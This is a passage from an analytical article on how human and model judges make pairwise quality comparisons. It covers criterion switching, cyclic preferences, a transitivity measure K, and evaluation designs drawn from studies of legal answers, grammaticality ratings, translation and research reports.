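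Yang and colleagues estimate how much of the original advantage was associated with length by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Length then accounts for 13.3 points of the advantage, half of the 26.6-point fall in the win rate. The excellent answers' win rate was originally 20.3 points above chance, which leaves 7 points for everything else. About two-thirds of the advantage was therefore associated with length, but the remaining share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

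This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased towards long answers. A longer legal answer may cover more exceptions and be more useful, and the rewriting may have improved the worse answers in other ways. The lawyers also didn't always pick the longer answer, or they would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs instead of 66.9%. But someone who did pick by length alone, without reading the answers, would have had perfectly transitive preferences and near-perfect agreement with the intended order.

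### Whether the experiment could reveal switching

JudgmentBench is a poor test of whether holistic judges switch criteria. The researchers told the model how good to make each answer in six respects, always setting all six to the same level: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. If the model followed these instructions perfectly, an excellent answer would beat a good one in all six. A lawyer could then decide one pair by depth and the next by precision and still get the intended order every time.

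The model probably didn't follow its instructions perfectly. The lawyers' preferences matched the intended order only two-thirds of the time, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 test comparisons. Some good answers may well have been more precise than the excellent ones, so switching criteria could have had some effect. But the design left much less room for this than ordinary legal work does, where one draft may be thorough but unclear and another clear but incomplete.

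Yang and colleagues also created answers with mixed qualities. One answer might be excellent in four respects, good in one and intermediate in the last, and its rival the reverse. GPT-5.4 chose the answer with the higher average in 58% of comparisons, while its rubric scores were higher for that answer 45% of the time. Comparison therefore still did better than rubric scoring, but only the model judged these pairs. Treating the answer with the higher average as correct also assumes that all six qualities matter equally, but a question about overall quality doesn't specify how to weight them.

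The main results don't show how consistent individual lawyers were either. If each comparison independently had a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, about 22% of triples would be cycles and K would be 0.11. But the same percentage would arise, with a K of 1, if a third of the lawyers ranked the answers as intended and the rest ranked them in a random but consistent order. Yang and colleagues have released the data on 510 triples, each judged by one lawyer, so other researchers could count the cycles.

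### What K means for overall quality

A low K for grammaticality probably means that the judge made mistakes, guessed, or considered things other than grammar. A low K for overall quality could also come from a judge who carefully applies several unrelated aspects. If the same judge has a high K for grammaticality on the same texts, carelessness is less likely to explain the low K for overall quality.

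K also depends on the texts being compared. It is higher when one text is better than the other on every aspect, because switching criteria then doesn't change which text the judge prefers. An evaluator therefore can't compare the K of a judge who saw answers like those in JudgmentBench with the K of one who compared drafts with different strengths.

A high K for overall quality means that the judge's answers nearly fit a single ranking. The judge may have weighed the aspects the same way every time, relied on an overall impression, or used one simple cue such as length. The six search assessors whose answers were 99% transitive had a broad criterion, so high consistency doesn't require a narrow one. But K alone is not enough to tell what the ranking measures, and a word like "quality" gives no definition to check it against.

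A low K is still a problem for anyone who wants a ranking, even if the judge did nothing wrong. But using K to decide which judges to keep is risky. An evaluator who removes everyone with a low K for overall quality could keep a judge who always picks the longer text and remove one who noticed a false claim in one pair and a muddled argument in the next.

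## Ways of holding the criterion fixed, and how well they work

Evaluators can influence which criterion a judge uses by changing the question, the instructions or the allowed answers. The table lists five common designs, which evaluators often combine.

| Design | What the judge sees | What the evaluator records | Switching it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question per criterion | Two items and one named property | One answer per pair for each property | Switching between the named properties, if judges can tell them apart |
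| Definition, examples and a qualifying test | Instructions and practice pairs before the real ones | A test result as well as the answers | Gradual changes in what the judge takes the word to mean |
| Scores before the comparison | Two items, which the judge scores one at a time | Two scores and a preference | None for certain, but preferences that contradict the scores become visible |
| A tie option | Two items and a third possible answer | A preference or a tie | Switching because two items are equal on the criterion |
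| Ranking three items at once | Three items together | One ranking, which gives three pairwise answers | Possibly some, but the answers can't form a cycle either way |

### Asking about one criterion at a time

The most direct approach is to ask about each property separately. This works only if judges can keep the properties apart. Langsford, Stephens and colleagues (2019), in *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, tested whether ordinary people can separate grammaticality from acceptability. They described acceptability as how natural a sentence sounds, which is close to fluency.

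The researchers recruited 324 people online. Each person rated 30 sentences for grammaticality and 30 others for acceptability, in separate blocks. The instructions for grammaticality were to mark down sentences with any error, however small, and to accept sentences without one, "even if they are badly written or unclear". People had to pass a quiz on the two definitions before they started, and the question stayed above every sentence. The researchers excluded 135 people, mostly for failing simple checks or answering too fast.

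The sentences were of types that linguists use to show that grammaticality and acceptability differ. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Type of sentence | Free of errors? | Acceptability | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses nested inside one another | Yes | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Verb doesn't agree with its subject | No | 2.9 to 3.0 | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| Verb agrees with its subject | Yes | 4.2 to 4.4 | 4.5 |

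When the instructions asked about grammar, people were harsher on agreement errors and more lenient on nested clauses, as they should have been. But they still rated the sentences with errors above the nested sentences without errors.

This is awkward for the example of the three train sentences. The first has nested clauses and the second has an agreement error, so many judges might choose the second even if the evaluator asks only about grammar. (The nested sentences in the experiment were mostly longer, so the train sentence might do better.)

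Langsford and colleagues then tested whether the two sets of ratings reflected one underlying quality or two. If there is one, sentence types that score higher for acceptability should also score higher for grammaticality, although the gaps between types may differ in size. The order of the 15 types was similar enough under both questions to be consistent with a single quality (p = .18). In both blocks, people may have been judging how well-formed each sentence seemed, and been more careful when asked about grammar.

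The result doesn't prove there is only one quality. In the researchers' simulations, the test often failed to detect a second quality if its correlation with the first was above 0.9. Other types of sentence might separate the two qualities. Because the ratings are averages over many people, they don't show how any one person would judge a particular pair.

If judges do put sentences in the same order under both questions, switching between the questions can't cause a cycle, because a cycle requires the two criteria to disagree on at least two pairs. The judge's K would be high and the ranking would be consistent, but it wouldn't really be a ranking by grammar. An evaluator who needs to measure grammar alone would probably do better to have trained people count errors than to rely on a carefully worded question.

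Separate questions seem to help more when the properties are less alike. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked long AI-written reports on research questions overall and also judged several properties separately. The researchers compared these judgments with automatic scores for the same properties. The automatic score for coverage, meaning how much of the necessary content a report contained, agreed with the experts' overall preferences on only 25% of pairs, but with their separate judgments of coverage on 58% of pairs in one group of questions and 60% in another. Asking separately made almost no difference for citation precision, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims. These figures come from only 60 and 75 pairs.

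None of this evidence is about cycles. Zhang and colleagues did count cycles of any length in *Back to Blackwell*, using 100 prompts, but their judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B. Single checklist items produced fewer cycles than a whole checklist. Cases where no answer beat all the others were also less common with single items. Cycles were still frequent under both methods when there were enough answers to compare.

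The model could have followed its instructions and still used several criteria, so the remaining cycles don't necessarily mean that it had cyclic preferences on a single criterion. Under the instructions for single items, the model had to ignore other aspects of quality, but it also had to judge whether each answer satisfied the request and had a suitable tone. A much better answer was described as one that was better at "balancing all relevant aspects of the instruction".

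The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Two answers often satisfy a single checklist item equally well, which leaves fewer strict preferences that could form a cycle. And the researchers averaged the results over items, so a prompt with many items could have a low average despite a cycle on one of them.

### Definitions and qualifying tests

An evaluator can define the criterion, give examples, and admit only judges who pass a test. But knowing a definition isn't enough. Judges in the sentence experiment had to pass a quiz on the definition before rating anything, and 108 of the 324 recruits still gave a wrong answer to one of two easy check sentences, for example by failing to reject "Him would have been fired". Some of them were probably just rushing.

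Practice on real pairs is a better test. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 annotators with at least a master's degree compared pairs of long research reports. Their guidelines defined four dimensions of quality and listed good and bad signs for each. Before starting, annotators had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs.

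A judge who switches criteria can often pass a test like this. Suppose the correct answers follow one criterion, but the judge decides 40% of pairs by an unrelated one. The two criteria agree on half the pairs, so the judge is wrong on only 20% and has a 63% chance of getting at least 16 of the 20 right. That judge's K would be 0.52.

The test becomes much stricter if the evaluator uses only practice pairs on which the criteria conflict, for example by pairing a clumsy sentence without errors with a smooth one that contains a mistake. The same judge would then be wrong 40% of the time and have only a 5% chance of passing.

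To catch later changes, Lv and colleagues mixed practice pairs into the real work at a rate of one in 20 and paused any annotator who fell below 80% over a window of 50 items. If the window counts only practice pairs, filling it would take an annotator 1,000 pairs, or more than a month at the maximum of 30 a day. If it counts all pairs, it contains only two or three practice pairs. The check would detect an annotator who had stopped paying attention, but it could easily miss a gradual change of criterion.

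### Scoring each item before comparing

Scores are numbers, so preferences that follow them are transitive as long as each item keeps the same score. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes an evaluation that collects both scores and preferences. Annotators see a prompt and two answers and score each answer from 1 ("flawed") to 5 ("perfect"). They can then mark common kinds of failure. Finally, they say which answer is better on a five-option scale with "Tie" in the middle.

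Scoring each answer makes the judge consider it on its own before comparing, which may encourage the kind of overall view that Tversky expected to produce transitive choices. But the final preference doesn't have to follow the scores. An annotator might also give the same answer a 3 beside a strong alternative and a 4 beside a weak one. And because the scores are for general quality, one answer can lose a point for a factual error and the next for its style.

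The evaluation couldn't have revealed cycles between models, because it compared each model only with one fixed competitor. If models X and Y both face Z but never each other, there is no complete triple to check.

Judges can also change their standard while scoring single items, as Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. Professional translators evaluated translations in three ways. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error with its type and severity, which a formula turned into a score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they only chose the better of two translations or declared a tie. The same three people evaluated each text in all three ways.

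| Result | Marking errors, one at a time | Marking errors, side by side | Choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between judges, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Same error marked alike in both translations, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Same error marked alike in both translations, English to German | 45% | 79% | – |
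| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

(For agreement, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

The figures for marking the same error alike are the most relevant here, because they measure whether one person treats the same fault the same way in two texts. When translators saw one translation at a time, they usually marked the same error differently. A ranking based on their scores would still be transitive, so counting cycles would not reveal this inconsistency.

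Some of the improvement is unsurprising, since a translator who has just marked an error in one translation can look for it in the other. But consistency also rose between translations that didn't appear together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Song and colleagues suggest that seeing translations side by side sharpened the annotators' standards. Practice could also explain the rise, because the translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024.

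The layout also affected which errors people noticed. With Chinese texts, translators marked more serious accuracy errors when they saw two translations, partly because they reclassified style or terminology problems as accuracy errors. Changing the layout can therefore change a criterion's weight even if the instructions stay the same.

All three methods picked the same winner in nine of the ten pairs of translation systems, and choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Simple choices may therefore be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which system is better overall. Agreement was lower with simple choices than with side-by-side marking, which Song and colleagues think is partly because translators had to weigh accuracy against style in their heads.

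### Tie options and tie-breakers

A tie option lets judges say that two items are equal on the criterion. In the earlier example with 100 pairs of sentences, system B won only because judges had to break 50 ties in grammar by fluency. If they could have declared ties, system A would have had 35 wins and 50 ties, which is a win rate of 60% when each tie counts as half a win, as in *Command A*.

Lv and colleagues required annotators to choose a winner in every pair because allowing ties in their pilot studies had made the borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data. They then took the majority vote of at least three annotators. Majority voting cancels out individual mistakes, but it doesn't help if everyone uses the same second criterion. In the example with 100 pairs, three annotators who all break ties by fluency would still produce a win for B.

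Under the same guidelines, annotators choose the report they prefer overall. The four dimensions have no fixed weights, because the researchers wanted to see how people trade them off. But when the dimensions favor different reports, annotators should prioritize alignment with the question, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Read literally, this means that alignment decides whenever the reports differ in it at all, which leaves little to trade off. Annotators also have to write down the main reason for each choice, so the researchers evidently expected the deciding factor to vary from pair to pair. With only two reports for each question, the preferences could not form a cycle.

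Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, which studied whether misleading hints trick language models into wrong answers. Annotators compared pairs of responses and had to put correctness first. They could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were "otherwise tied in correctness and signal handling", where signal handling means how well a response dealt with the hint.

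Whether this rule can produce cycles depends on what "tied" means. Suppose summary P has no errors, Q has one and R has two, and that R is the best written and P the worst.

| Pair | Answer if "tied" means equally many errors | Answer if "tied" means a difference of at most one error |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P | Q |
| Q and R | Q | R |
| P and R | P | P |

If "tied" means exactly equally correct, the order is P, Q, R. A judge who reads it as "about equally correct" will produce a cycle while following the instruction faithfully, because under that reading the instruction is Tversky's threshold rule. The priority order used by Lv and colleagues carries the same risk, since nobody can detect very small differences in how well two long reports answer a question.

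The looser meaning could cause few problems in Sun and colleagues' task. Annotators could see a reference answer for each question, so a final answer was normally either right or wrong.

The results also suggest that style rarely decided annotators' judgments. When annotators judged responses under a single condition, such as with a misleading hint, they marked about half the pairs as ties, both bad, or impossible to judge. Their judgments matched those of an automatic scorer that looked only at the final answer in 97% to 99.6% of pairs. If annotators had often used style to break ties, they would have disagreed with the scorer much more. Agreement fell to 88% when they judged four conditions together or compared responses with and without the hint. Those questions were broader, but they also required annotators to read and combine more responses.

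For criteria that come in degrees, an evaluator can avoid the cycle by defining fixed grades. Judges might first sort the summaries into those with no errors and those with one or two, and then compare style only within a grade. P would come first, followed by R and then Q. The ranking is always transitive if each summary keeps the same grade in every comparison. But the grade boundaries are arbitrary, so a one-error difference puts P above Q regardless of style, even though the same difference is ignored between Q and R.

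### Ranking several items at once

Hwang and colleagues' experts compared three reports at a time and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The researchers then converted each ranking into three pairwise answers. There are 13 ways to rank three items, counting ties, and they correspond exactly to the 13 transitive sets of answers among the 27 possible sets. A ranking can't produce the other 14, which include both cycles, so K is always 1.

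An expert could still put the first report above the second for its coverage and the second above the third for its citations, and the result would be an ordinary ranking. *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had annotators rank videos from four models on each of three dimensions. Naming the dimension may have kept annotators to one criterion. If it didn't, none of the four triples in each ranking could have shown a cycle.

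Ranking may reduce switching, as Kaufman and colleagues suspected in their study of electoral districts, or it may only hide it. An evaluator could check by showing some of the same pairs separately on another day, or by also asking about each criterion.

### Combining the criteria afterwards

An evaluator who asks about several criteria separately may still need a single result. Counting which item wins on more criteria can lead to a cycle, as with the three universities. A weighted average of scores can't. Lv and colleagues use the formula

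S = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

where *v*ᵢ is a report's score on criterion *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that criterion. In their system, one language model writes the criteria and weights for each question and another gives the scores, but the formula works equally well with human scores.

The choice of weights can matter a great deal. In the threshold rule example, sentences A, B and C scored 2, 3 and 4 for grammar and 6, 4 and 2 for fluency.

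| Weight of grammar to fluency | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 | A, B, C |
| 2 to 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | All tied |
| 3 to 1 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.50 | C, B, A |

None of these rankings is correct until someone decides how much grammar matters. But if the evaluator publishes the separate scores and the weights, readers who disagree with the weights can calculate their own ranking. Overall preferences don't allow this, because each judge chose the weights privately and may have changed them from pair to pair.

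Asking a separate question for each criterion is expensive. Comparing every pair of ten systems on four criteria takes 180 judgments instead of 45. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports overall, and 90 minutes when they also judged the separate properties. At their average pay of $31 an hour, the cost per set of three reports rose from about $25 to about $47.

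A list of criteria can also leave out something important, which may partly explain why lawyers in JudgmentBench did better with overall comparisons than with checklists. In Hwang and colleagues' study, a simple average of the four automatic scores matched the experts' overall preferences on 51.6% of pairs. No single score did better than 47.3%, and two experts agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The average therefore captured much of what the experts cared about, but their preferences also seemed to depend on qualities outside the four scores, such as organisation and flow. The experts also had different priorities. One expert's overall rankings most closely followed their own judgments of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims.

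Evaluators can look for missing criteria by asking for an overall preference after the separate questions, as Hwang and colleagues did. If a judge often prefers the report with the lower weighted score, the weights may not match that judge's priorities, or the list may lack a criterion the judge is using.
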